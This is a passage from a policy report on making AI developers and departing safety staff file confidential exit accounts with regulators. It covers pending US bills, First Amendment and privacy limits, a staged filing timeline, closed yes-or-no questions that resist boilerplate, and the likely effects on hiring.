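| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models by agreement with developers | No | More than 100 technical staff, by its own account |

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. It is part of the European Commission, which can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding information. Its questions must concern the company's duties under the AI Act, so it could ask why a safety test was shortened from six weeks to two, but it has no general power to ask why the tester resigned. It also can't compel the tester to answer, although she could write to it through the online whistleblower tool that Kodama and Chen describe.

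California splits the work between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and it could do little with a disputed resignation except pass it on. The attorney general would be a better recipient because that office can demand documents and seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. It would still need technical help to judge whether two weeks was enough for a cyber test.

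CAISI and the UK institute have staff who could make that judgement, but developers work with both voluntarily. If either asked an awkward question about a departure, the company could decline to answer and might give it less access to the next model. A legislature could therefore send filings to a body with legal powers and let that body ask CAISI for technical advice.

### What the pending federal bills would do

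The most obvious place for a federal duty is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive confidential reports from developers and the public. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They would also hire outside auditors, and the largest developers would need a licensed verification organisation with access to records and staff.

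The bill doesn't require anyone to report a departure, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no section on whistleblowers. Under the bill, the Under Secretary "shall" review every report from a developer but only "may" review those from members of the public. If the head of cyber testing wrote in as a private citizen, officials could lawfully leave her letter unread. The reporting channel also would not clearly cover a shortened test.

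An amendment could extend the mandatory review to leavers' statements. It could also require that a copy of each exit filing go to the verification organisation, which must report at least every six months and could interview the leaver's successor. That would make a filing harder to ignore, because an outside body would know that the regulator had it.

As introduced, the bill would also block much of what a state might want to do. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Incident reporting includes events during a model's evaluation that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm. A state law requiring a company to report an objection to a shortened test would probably fall within that category, but one requiring only notice that a safety post is vacant might not. A law giving leavers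 the right to write to a state attorney general would be even more likely to survive, since it imposes no reporting duty on the developer. The bill also exempts laws of general application, so a state could cover safety-critical staff in every industry, though that would be a much larger project.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That wording could have blocked a state exit duty written only for AI developers. Other parts of the draft would have suited a federal exit duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it included whistleblower protections, and Broadband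 Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have given CAISI a statutory basis and $300 million over three years.

Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the package's authors later split it into separate bills to suit the House's committees. The FRONTIER Act's limits on states cover fewer subjects than the June draft's, but they have no expiry date.

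Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and protect whistleblowers. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could also block a state exit-filing requirement. Baker Botts describes it as an early, private draft and does not mention a duty to report departures.

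The November elections may help the states. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. A summary she released on 19 November describes "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If the federal law did not cover departures, there would be a good argument that a state duty is more protective, although a court might have to decide. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan has not released the full text.

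In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Scott Wiener, a new member of Congress who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, wants federal whistleblower protections. None of the plans in these accounts includes an exit-disclosure duty.

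States that act first may meet opposition from the White House. In February, it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there, and the bill died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Companies have a more practical objection. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel that conflicting state definitions create uncertainty for developers (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). With exit duties in three states, one resignation could require three filings with different deadlines and definitions of safety staff. States could avoid most of that by adopting the same form.

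### How far the First Amendment allows compelled disclosure

A US company that objects to an exit filing will probably argue that the government is forcing it to speak. Courts are most tolerant of forced disclosure in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised no-win, no-fee cases to mention that clients who lost might still owe litigation costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business offers if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

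*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Supreme Court said the lenient test did not apply, because the notice was about someone else's services and abortion was a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since held that a factual statement isn't controversial just because it relates to a disputed issue.

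Two appeals-court rulings concern a duty closer to an exit filing. Congress required listed companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to say, in a filing to the SEC and on their websites, that the products had not been found "DRC conflict free". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the requirement to make that statement, in 2014 and again in 2015, but left in place the duties to investigate and to file a report. The judges objected to making a company publicly condemn itself on a contested moral question.

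A California law required large social media companies to tell the attorney general how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, and the attorney general would publish their reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, and found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies express opinions on disputed subjects.

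These cases suggest that the wording of an exit filing matters a great deal. "She resigned because we neglected safety" resembles the conflict-minerals label. "On 3 March the head of research cut the test from six weeks to two" gives a checkable fact about a decision without requiring the company to say whether it was wise.

Supporters of a confidential filing can cite *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld a requirement that an investment manager report its holdings to the SEC. The court stressed that the commission was the only audience and did not decide whether the holdings could be published. Companies routinely give regulators facts about accidents and finances that they would rather keep private. A confidential filing also doesn't force a company to take a public position.

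Keeping exit filings confidential may not be enough to protect a disclosure law in court. The Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their donor lists, even though California had promised to keep the lists secret. The state had demanded far more than it needed. That ruling concerned freedom of association, which an exit filing affects much less. But a company could make a similar argument if a law required a filing for every engineer's departure and the regulator read hardly any of them. *Zauderer* doesn't settle the matter either, since an exit filing is not an advertisement. Still, the SEC's rule requiring public disclosure of directors' disagreements has operated for decades, so a rule can survive even when it requires publication.

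A confidential factual filing probably has a better chance in court than a public one, but it could lose that advantage if the regulator can later publish the company's own words. A judge may then treat the filing as compelled publication from the start. The regulator should therefore publish its own findings instead. A duty on the leaver would be harder to defend, because a private person explaining a resignation isn't selling anything. That is another reason to limit the duty to a few senior posts and to questions of fact.

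### Privacy and public-records law

An exit filing contains personal data about the leaver and every manager it names. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process such data to meet a legal obligation, but the law that creates the obligation must be proportionate to its aim. Health data needs a stronger justification, so the form should not ask about illness.

Publication is harder to justify. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to details of companies' ultimate owners. The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a serious aim but found that public access went further than necessary. A public register of researchers' reasons for resigning would be at least as intrusive.

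A foreign statute doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR or its UK equivalent. If Congress required Google DeepMind to report the departure of a researcher in London, the company would need another legal basis for sharing the researcher's data, probably its legitimate interests. It would also have to follow the rules on sending personal data abroad. An agreement between regulators would be simpler. The British authority could collect the filing and pass on what its American counterpart needed.

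People can normally ask to see the data an organisation holds about them. The leaver should keep that right in full, but the statute needs a narrow exception so that a manager cannot use the right to find out which junior colleague supported the leaver's account.

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. Its exemptions for confidential business information and personal privacy would cover much of an exit filing, but a requester could sue and a court might order parts of it released. The FRONTIER Act exempts verification organisations' reports from such requests. It has no matching exemption for the confidential reports that developers and the public submit, and exit filings would need a similar exemption. SB 53 exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, but the legislature would have to add exit filings.

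The exemption should not cover the regulator's log of when it opened each file and what it did next. That log, with names removed, may be outsiders' only way to find out whether anyone is reading the filings.

### Why totals can't protect three people

Regulators often protect individuals by publishing totals, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary report incidents to Congress in anonymised and aggregated form. Aggregation works badly for departures, because if three covered people leave a company in a year, their names will usually be on LinkedIn. A report of three departures and three unresolved safety objections would then reveal what all three told the regulator.

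Reporting that one of the three departing staff objected is only slightly safer. A reader would at first give each person a one-in-three chance of being the objector. But if the reader learns that one posted a warm farewell and another left to have a baby, they will settle on the third. That guess may be wrong, in which case a future employer will blame someone who never complained.

Quarterly totals are worse, because a quarter with a single departure reveals that person's answer. If three departures fall at random across the year, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one quarter has exactly one departure, since the only exception is all three falling in the same quarter.

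Statistical agencies deal with this by withholding small numbers. The US Medicare agency, for example, does not release counts of patients between one and ten. Under that rule, the regulator could publish this company's figure only if it was zero. It could combine five such companies over three years and report 12 objections among 45 leavers, from which a reader could infer about a 27% chance that any one leaver had objected. But readers would not know which company had the problem, or in which year.

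### A staged design

Since the public can usually find out who has left, the law could reasonably require the company to announce departures and protect only the reasons for them. The table applies this design to the head of cyber testing, who left on Friday 20 March 2026. It counts business days and ignores public holidays.

| Deadline | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10, 3 April | The company posts a notice giving the post, the last working day and the person now responsible | The public |
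| Day 10, 3 April | The company and the leaver each send the regulator a sealed account | The regulator |
| Day 30, 1 May | The regulator has exchanged the accounts and received both replies | The regulator, the company and the leaver |
| Day 60, 12 June | The regulator tells both sides in writing whether it will act, and why | The same three |
| Third departure within 12 months | The regulator must inspect, then publish a summary of what it found | The public sees the summary |

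The public notice should not say whether the person resigned or was dismissed. Reporting a dismissal would damage the person's reputation before anyone had checked the reason, and the regulator will already have that information. The notice need not name the person either, although anyone who knows the company could identify someone who held a senior post.

The last step depends on how many people the law covers. With 12 named posts and an average of three departures a year, the company would reach the limit of three by chance in about 58% of years, assuming people leave independently. With 24 departures a year, it would reach the limit almost every year, usually within weeks. The count should therefore include only the named posts.

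Even then, 58% is far too high for publishing both accounts automatically. Ordinary turnover would expose private disputes in most years, and everyone would write their account expecting it to become public. The rate is tolerable for inspections, because five developers would produce about three a year, which would take one official about 60 working days at 20 days each.

If a legislature wants to set a threshold for making the regulator publish a fuller account of the disputes, it could count only departures in which someone recorded an unresolved safety objection. If one departure in six involves such an objection, a company with three departures a year would average one every two years. Three such departures within a year would happen by chance about once in 70 years. The regulator should still write the account itself and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

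Companies will object that news of an inspection prompted by three ordinary departures could frighten investors. The regulator could reduce that harm by keeping the inspection confidential until it finishes, and by saying plainly in the summary if it found nothing wrong. Companies could try to avoid an inspection by paying the third person to stay until the first departure was more than a year old. The regulator should therefore be free to inspect after a single departure, and should do so if the leaver's account describes a serious danger that the regulator can check.

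## Writing questions that do not produce boilerplate

The regulator needs facts to decide whether to act on a departure. But companies tend to fill mandatory disclosure forms with boilerplate, wording that satisfies the rule but would be true of almost any case.

### How a filing loses its content

Suppose a law requires an AI company to "state the reason for departure" of the head of cyber testing, who resigned over the shortened test. Her manager drafts an honest answer: "She thought two weeks was too short to test the model." A company lawyer worries that if the model later helps someone attack a hospital, the victims could quote that sentence to show that the company knew about the objection. The lawyer proposes "She left to pursue other opportunities" instead, which is probably true, since she will presumably work somewhere else, and would be of little use as evidence in court.

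When the regulator accepts a filing without comment, lawyers copy its wording for the next person who leaves, because wording that has passed once is safer than anything new. Law firms that advise several developers also reuse it for other clients, even if the filings are confidential.

After a few years, perhaps nineteen filings in twenty contain the same sentence. A company that writes something specific then seems to be admitting to a scandal, even if the quarrel was minor. Companies with innocent explanations therefore use the standard sentence too, and the regulator can't tell them from companies with something to hide.

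Cautious wording seems to protect companies, so a lawyer who insists on it is doing the job properly. Allen Huang and Amy Zang, accounting scholars at HKUST, found that the legal language in US companies' mandatory risk disclosures safeguards the companies against litigation (HKUST, 2022).

### Reasons that companies and directors leave out

Most companies that change auditors don't explain why. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors, found that more than 1,400 US companies switched auditors in 2005 and that nearly three-quarters of the changes came without a reason, according to Accounting Today's *Glass Lewis Makes Case for Upping Auditor-Swap Disclosures*. The next year, it counted 1,322 companies that switched and more than 1,000 unexplained changes, according to Corporate Crime Reporter.

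Many of these companies probably had nothing to hide. In a survey reported in CFO, 67% of 135 finance chiefs and controllers wanted the SEC to revise the rule. A partner at Grant Thornton complained that because transparency wasn't required, every change looked bad and the good reasons for switching stayed hidden. But companies could have volunteered those reasons. Few did, which suggests that habit and legal caution account for much of the silence.

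Making the reason compulsory might not have helped. In a 2008 draft published on govinfo, a US Treasury advisory committee recommended that companies state the reason for every auditor change in plain English. Ernst & Young warned that this would produce "boilerplate disclosure that is of little benefit to investors" and preferred a longer list of objective criteria. BDO Seidman pointed out that an auditor has no basis to confirm or deny a client's subjective reasons. Both accounting firms had an interest in the outcome, but their objections apply equally to a researcher asked to confirm why a company thinks she left.

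The date of an auditor's dismissal has been a better sign of accounting problems than the company's explanation. Companies usually hire an auditor early in the fiscal year, so a company that fires its auditor after the second quarter has changed its mind within months. Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens found that dismissals in the second half of the year or during the year-end audit work raised the chance of a later accounting correction by roughly 40%, Notre Dame reports. Yet companies that fired their auditors late were no more likely to disclose a dispute than those that fired them early. An earlier version of the study, which CFO described, covered 3,976 dismissals and estimated that late ones roughly doubled the odds of a correction. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both versions the timing predicted corrections and the disclosures added little.

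AI researchers have no yearly renewal season, so the date they leave is less informative. An exit form should still record how many days before or after a model release the person left. If someone leaves two weeks before a launch, when most colleagues would stay to finish, a follow-up phone call is worthwhile.

Departing directors are not much more forthcoming than companies. *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) examines the reasons independent directors gave for resigning. Directors were more likely to resign when the company was about to perform poorly and when they had more reputation to lose. The evidence was consistent with directors obscuring why they had left. An earlier version, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, lists shares in the company, business relationships and future board seats as things a director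 might be protecting. The researchers inferred concealment from what happened after the resignations, so some of these directors may have given their real reason and just happened to leave before the company did poorly.

The few directors who do protest may add little new information. Eckstein and Granov note in *The Sound of Silence* (2024) that these directors leave after the conflict has been publicly exposed.

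### Mrinank Sharma's letter

People also write vaguely when no company lawyer has drafted the text. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on X in February 2026. He warned that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the organisation, where he said there was constant pressure to set aside what matters most.

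The remark about pressure at Anthropic would interest any regulator, but an inspector could not act on it because Sharma did not identify a model, a decision, a date or a manager. He may have had a particular episode in mind and left it out from tact or confidentiality. Or he may have been describing a gradual unease that no single episode would explain, in which case he could not honestly have been more specific.

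Sharma had no duty to report to a regulator, but someone in the same frame of mind who had to "state the reason for departure" on a form would probably write much the same thing as he wrote in his farewell letter. A good form would have required him to say whether he had objected to anything in writing. Even a "no" would have been useful, because the regulator would have learned that his concern was of another kind.

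### Repetition in annual reports

Risk disclosures in US annual reports are the longest record of how answers to an open-ended question change over time. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across all companies that year.

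The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Boilerplate tripled, so its share of the text also rose. The median number of words in sentences repeated within the same report rose from 800 to almost 3,300. References to specific people, places, dates and amounts became less frequent.

Nearly all the growth came from asset values, internal controls and risk factors, three subjects on which regulators had introduced new requirements. Companies for which a requirement was less relevant often responded with especially generic text. A drafter should therefore let a company answer "not applicable" instead of requiring a paragraph.

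Dyer and colleagues used software to find the most representative paragraph on risk factors. The result was a paragraph about losing key staff, in which the company warns that it depends on its officers and technical personnel and that many of them would be hard to replace. A company could print that paragraph every year, whether or not its head of research had just resigned.

Differences in litigation risk did little to explain why the reports became longer and more generic, which complicates the lawyer's story above. Fear of lawsuits may still matter, since a comparison between companies can't detect a fear they all share. But a requirement to write something seems to produce generic text even where the legal danger is modest, so protecting companies from lawsuits would not be enough to make their reports specific. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*,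 advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one of the study's findings, because the study takes such a broad view.

### Whether specific wording is worth having

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific a risk disclosure was by counting its names of people, places and organisations, dates, percentages and sums of money, then dividing by the total number of words. When a company filed a more specific disclosure, its share price moved more in the three days around the filing, and investors traded more of its shares. To check that they were not just detecting unusual companies, they matched each company's 2006 score to its filings from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the disclosure, and found that the effect disappeared.

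They also studied Morgan Stanley's analysts, who had to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation for each company. The gap between the two reliably predicted how much the share price would differ from the analyst's main forecast, but only for companies with more specific disclosures.

These results are harder to apply to AI developers. Companies with the most valuable commercial secrets wrote less specifically, and the market reacted to specific wording only where secrets mattered less. AI developers' secrets are among the most closely guarded of any company's. Confidential filing should reduce the concern about revealing secrets, but not the fear of lawsuits. The specificity measure can also be gamed, since a filing padded with irrelevant dates would score well.

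Even dull text can be informative if someone compares it with last year's. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen studied changes in the wording of routine company reports. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018), they found that these changes strongly predicted later changes in the share price, although investors hardly reacted when the reports came out.

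An AI regulator could use the same method. If a developer has written "left to pursue other opportunities" fifteen times and then writes "left by mutual agreement", an official should ask what was different. But the method would work less well on exit filings, which might contain thirty words rather than the tens of thousands in an annual report. A developer with three filings a year would barely have a usual wording. Once companies learned that the regulator was comparing filings, their lawyers would also make sure the wording never changed.

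The regulator can do more by refusing boilerplate before it becomes the accepted wording. Hope and colleagues describe an SEC official who told a building-materials company that a risk disclosure was "too broad and generic", and that he could not see why the risk would be unique to it. An AI regulator could return any explanation that the company might have written about a different person. Asking for a summary is less promising. The American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* describes an experiment with 100 retail investors. A two-page summary of the kind the SEC requires for long risk disclosures did not change their judgements.

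### Four questions in place of one

The form should ask about events rather than the "reason for departure", because the company may not know the person's motive and the regulator can't check it. In the table, "yes" is always the answer that calls for more information, so a company can't hide a problem by misreading the question.

| Question, covering the past 12 months | How a company could mislead with a true "no" | Definition that prevents this | Record that could contradict a false "no" |
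|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person object in writing to a model release? | It counts only formal memos | "In writing" includes chat messages, comments on documents and meeting notes. "Release" includes use inside the company | The message and any reply |
| Did the company shorten or skip an evaluation the person worked on? | Managers revise the plan first, so the test runs to its new length | Compare the test with the first plan that a manager approved | Planning notes and computer logs of the test |
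| Did the person's team receive less computing power than the company had promised? | It counts machines the team could use only when nobody else wanted them | Count only capacity reserved for the team, quarter by quarter | Allocation records |
| Did the person sign a settlement connected with the departure? | It calls the payment a consultancy fee | Include any benefit given for dropping a complaint, ending an investigation or promising silence | The contract and payment records |

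A "yes" should require only the date, the people involved and the location of the main documents. For the head of cyber testing, the company would answer "no" to the question about releases, because she objected to the length of a test, not to a launch. It would answer "yes" to the question about evaluations and add "six weeks planned, two completed, decision of 3 March", which an inspector could use to start work.

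Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI would have fit under the question on computing power. The company and the leaver should answer the same four questions in their sealed accounts, and the leaver should be allowed to answer "don't know". If their answers differ, the official knows which record to request.

Closed questions are not enough by themselves. The auditor form already asks one, whether there was a disagreement, and its answers arguably predict nothing. Calderon, Ofobike and Cheh looked at a small sample of these forms in *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?* and found boilerplate and a "check-the-box" approach to compliance. But this question depends on judgement, because people can dispute whether an argument amounts to a "disagreement", as Hewlett-Packard's lawyers demonstrated. An AI regulator could ask about facts instead, such as whether a test planned for six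 weeks ran for the full six weeks. Form U5's yes-or-no questions are closer to what the regulator needs, because they ask about particular events.

Someone also has to follow up on the answers. Notre Dame describes how the SEC directly asked Blue Wave Group in 2010 why it had fired its auditor. Blue Wave replied that the auditor had misrepresented its expertise and had assigned an associate who was still a student as the main contact. This was far more detail than the standard form elicits. But Blue Wave put all the blame on the auditor, so even a specific answer needs to be checked against the other side's account.

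### Why a false "no" is easier to punish

A regulator would have to prove that "She left to pursue other opportunities" was misleading in order to penalise it. The company would point out that she did take another job. It could add, perhaps rightly, that it had no way of knowing which of her reasons mattered most.

A false "no" is simpler to prove, and the regulator doesn't have to establish a motive. If the company denies that it shortened an evaluation, the regulator needs the approved plan, the log showing when the test ended, and evidence that the person who signed the form knew or should have known about both.

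American perjury law shows why the question has to be precise. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully answered that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own past account. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because the statute did not cover answers that were literally true but evasive. It was the questioner's job to press for a direct reply, and an exit form can require one by accepting only "yes" or "no".

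Suppose, for illustration, that the fine for a misleading filing is $10 million, and that the regulator can prove three in ten false denials but only one in fifty misleading vague sentences. The expected penalty is then $3 million for a false denial and $200,000 for a misleading vague sentence. A gap like this also benefits honest companies, because a careful "no" is more believable when lying would be expensive. A vague sentence doesn't earn the same trust, since it costs honest and dishonest companies about the same.

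Closed questions may also reduce the stigma of candour. At a developer that encourages debate, many researchers will object in writing to some release during the year, so "yes" should be a common answer when companies are asked about such objections. Because every developer is asked the same question, a company that answers "yes" is not volunteering an accusation against itself.

### What closed questions miss

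The form covers only problems that its drafters anticipated. Zoë Hitzig, who objected to advertising, and Josh Engels, who objected to the pace of the industry, might each have truthfully answered "no" to all four questions. A researcher who raised a concern only in conversation would also have no "yes" answers, however serious the concern.

Companies can adapt to the questions as well. A developer can avoid reports that it gave a team less computing power than promised by never promising a fixed amount, and its managers can avoid reports that they shortened a test by approving only two weeks for it from the start. The regulator could partly address this by adding a fifth question that changes each year, while keeping the other four fixed so that it can compare answers over time.

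The leaver's form should end with one open question: "What should the regulator ask the company about?" Many people will leave it blank, but suggesting a question is less hostile than making an accusation. Someone like Sharma might find it easier to write "ask how the last three release decisions were made" than to say what was wrong with them.

### What to expect from filings about AI developers

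Past reforms suggest a new form works best at first. Dyer and colleagues found that annual reports became easier to read between 1998 and 2000, probably because the SEC had begun requiring plain English, and then harder to read every year until their data ended in 2013. The first exit filings from AI developers will probably be uneven and sometimes revealing, because lawyers will not yet know what the regulator accepts. Five years later, the free text will probably be boilerplate, but the closed answers should still be informative if someone checks them.

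The table turns this into predictions that a regulator could test. The percentages are rough guesses.

| Measure | First year | Fifth year | What would show the prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of free-text explanations that largely repeat an earlier filing | Under 30% | Over 60% | The share stays below 40% |
| Share of "yes" answers with a date and a document the regulator can find | Over 80% | Over 80% | The share falls below half |
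| False denials among "no" answers checked at random | Under 5% | Under 5% | More than 10% are false |

Random checks can be small. If one in ten "no" answers is false, checking 30 of them at random gives the regulator a 96% chance of finding at least one false answer. If one in twenty is false, the chance is 79%. Announcing the checks in advance may also discourage some false answers.

Even if all three predictions hold, the questions could be about the wrong things. The regulator can check whether serious safety problems come to light more often after a filing with a "yes" than after one with four "no" answers. Suppose five developers make 120 filings a year in total, and 20 of them contain a "yes". If problems followed 4 of those 20 and 10 of the other 100, the difference could easily be chance. After five years at the same rates, the regulator would be comparing 20 in 100 with 50 in 500.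 Chance alone would seldom produce that difference, although the result would be weaker if several filings were about the same problem. If the two rates were about equal after five years, the regulator should replace the questions.

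## Effects on hiring, internal candour and the honesty of both accounts

Even well-chosen questions could do harm if AI developers responded by hiring fewer of the people who might have to answer them. A company that expects a safety researcher to leave and send the regulator a damaging statement has a reason to keep the post empty or give it to someone who rarely objects. It could also put known critics in jobs the duty doesn't cover.

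### What a possible filing adds to the cost of a hire

Suppose a new safety researcher has a 40% chance of leaving within two years, and one exit in ten produces an adverse filing, which reports a serious objection the company never resolved. If each adverse filing costs the company $5 million in legal fees, staff time and delayed releases, the expected cost is 0.4 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $200,000 per hire.

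The 40% figure is probably too high. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Those rates would put the expected cost between $100,000 and $165,000. But they cover all staff, and safety researchers may leave at a different rate. The market has also changed. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Slower hiring could explain some of that fall.

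An extra $200,000 would add 18% to the cost of two years' pay for an engineer on Anthropic's self-reported median of about $557,000 a year. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some top OpenAI researchers can earn more than $10 million a year, and for them the same sum would add at most 1%. The duty is therefore more likely to discourage junior hires than senior ones, which supports asking most covered staff for only a short record when they leave.

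The calculation changes if the company has to file for every exit, because a filing is no longer a sign that something went wrong. Suppose this cuts the cost of an adverse filing to $3 million, and that each filing, adverse or not, costs $5,000 to prepare.

| Rule | Share of exits with an adverse filing | Cost of each adverse filing | Expected cost per hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files only after adverse exits | 10% | $5 million | $200,000 |
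| Company files after every exit | 10% | $3 million | $122,000 |
| Company files after every exit, and more leavers report objections | 15% | $3 million | $182,000 |

The last row allows for people who would have kept quiet but will answer if the regulator asks everyone. Getting their answers is a large part of the duty's purpose, so a legislature shouldn't count on universal filing to keep the drawbacks small.

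Universal filing also gives the company a reason to prefer agreeable candidates. If a known critic's exit has a 20% chance of producing an adverse filing and an agreeable candidate's has a 2% chance, the critic's expected cost is $360,000 higher under the first rule. Under universal filing, at $3 million per adverse filing, it is still $216,000 higher.

Companies also gain from hiring safety staff. A researcher who lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by 0.04 percentage points has repaid the $200,000. And the duty doesn't cause the whole $5 million, because a researcher with a serious objection can publish it without the duty, as David Robinson did in The Atlantic.

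A regulator could see from the register of covered staff whether a developer had cut its safety teams since the duty began, but would find it harder to tell whether the company had started hiring more agreeable people. A fall in written objections per researcher would be a warning sign, although the company might have begun to fix problems earlier.

### What happened when directors' jobs became riskier

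No AI developer has worked under an exit-disclosure duty, so evidence on deterrence has to come from other jobs. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act and new stock-exchange rules gave directors more work and legal risk, and required listed companies to have more independent directors.

Linck, Netter and Yang (2008), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, examined the boards of 8,327 companies between 1989 and 2005. After the Act, boards became larger and included more lawyers, financial experts and retired executives, and fewer people who were running another company. In a sample of about 1,100 mostly larger companies, median pay per director rose 51% after inflation, from $74,488 in 2001 to $112,745 in 2004, while chief executives' pay rose 24%. Insurance against lawsuits also became much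 more expensive.

The Act probably explains only part of the pay rise. Directors' pay relative to companies' market value rose by 24% in those three years, after rising by 27% in the three years before. Linck and colleagues also point out that a falling stock market, a recession and the scandals were changing boards at the same time. They did not try to measure the Act's benefits.

Companies did not respond to the higher price by appointing fewer directors, but the law required them to have independent directors. An exit-disclosure duty alone would not require a developer to employ anyone in safety, so developers might not respond the same way. A legislature worried that the duty would deter hiring could also require developers to fill certain posts, such as head of dangerous-capability testing.

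India provides stronger evidence that personal risk drives people away. Its Companies Act of 2013 made independent directors personally liable for wrongdoing that they knew about and consented to, or failed to prevent through lack of diligence. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, studied companies on India's National Stock Exchange from 2009 to 2016. The share of independent directors leaving each year rose from 10.2% to 13.9%, mostly because more of them resigned early. Departures of inside directors, whom the reform did not affect, did not increase significantly.

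Some of the directors who left were experts whom companies would have wanted to keep. Others had poor attendance records, and the directors who stayed came to more meetings. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen estimate that the replacements lowered company value by 1.16%. India was changing other governance rules in the same years, but the researchers tested for these changes and concluded that they did not explain the result.

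An Indian director faced unlimited liability for fraud and possible criminal penalties. Caps on directors' pay and limits on insurance also kept companies from compensating directors for the risk. A head of safety who had to write an honest exit statement would face far less risk, so the effect should be smaller. The study also measures whether people avoid a job, while the main worry about an exit duty is that companies will avoid hiring certain people. UK firms' complaints about recruiting senior managers have the same limitation.

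Other research on directors gives mixed results. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* reports that after a 1999 US court ruling made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring, companies recruited better directors, but only from some groups of candidates. By contrast, *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that companies added better-qualified people to the committees that set pay when a Delaware court made it easier for shareholders to challenge directors' pay awards. An AI developer might likewise hire a more careful head of safety, whose decisions would be easier to defend.

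### Security chiefs after Uber and SolarWinds

A chief information security officer's job is closer to a safety researcher's, because both look for weaknesses that colleagues would rather not hear about. In 2022, a US court convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for covering up a data theft. ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating* gives his sentence as three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

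The SolarWinds case raised a different worry among security chiefs, that their internal warnings could be used against them. Hackers, widely believed to be working for Russia, had hidden malicious code in the company's software. In October 2023, the SEC accused the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors about its defences. Part of the case rested on Brown's internal warnings, including a 2018 presentation in which he wrote that the state of security left the company "in a very vulnerable state". Thirty current and former security chiefs told the court that using such documents against their writers would "chill internal discussions and candid self-assessments", according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*.

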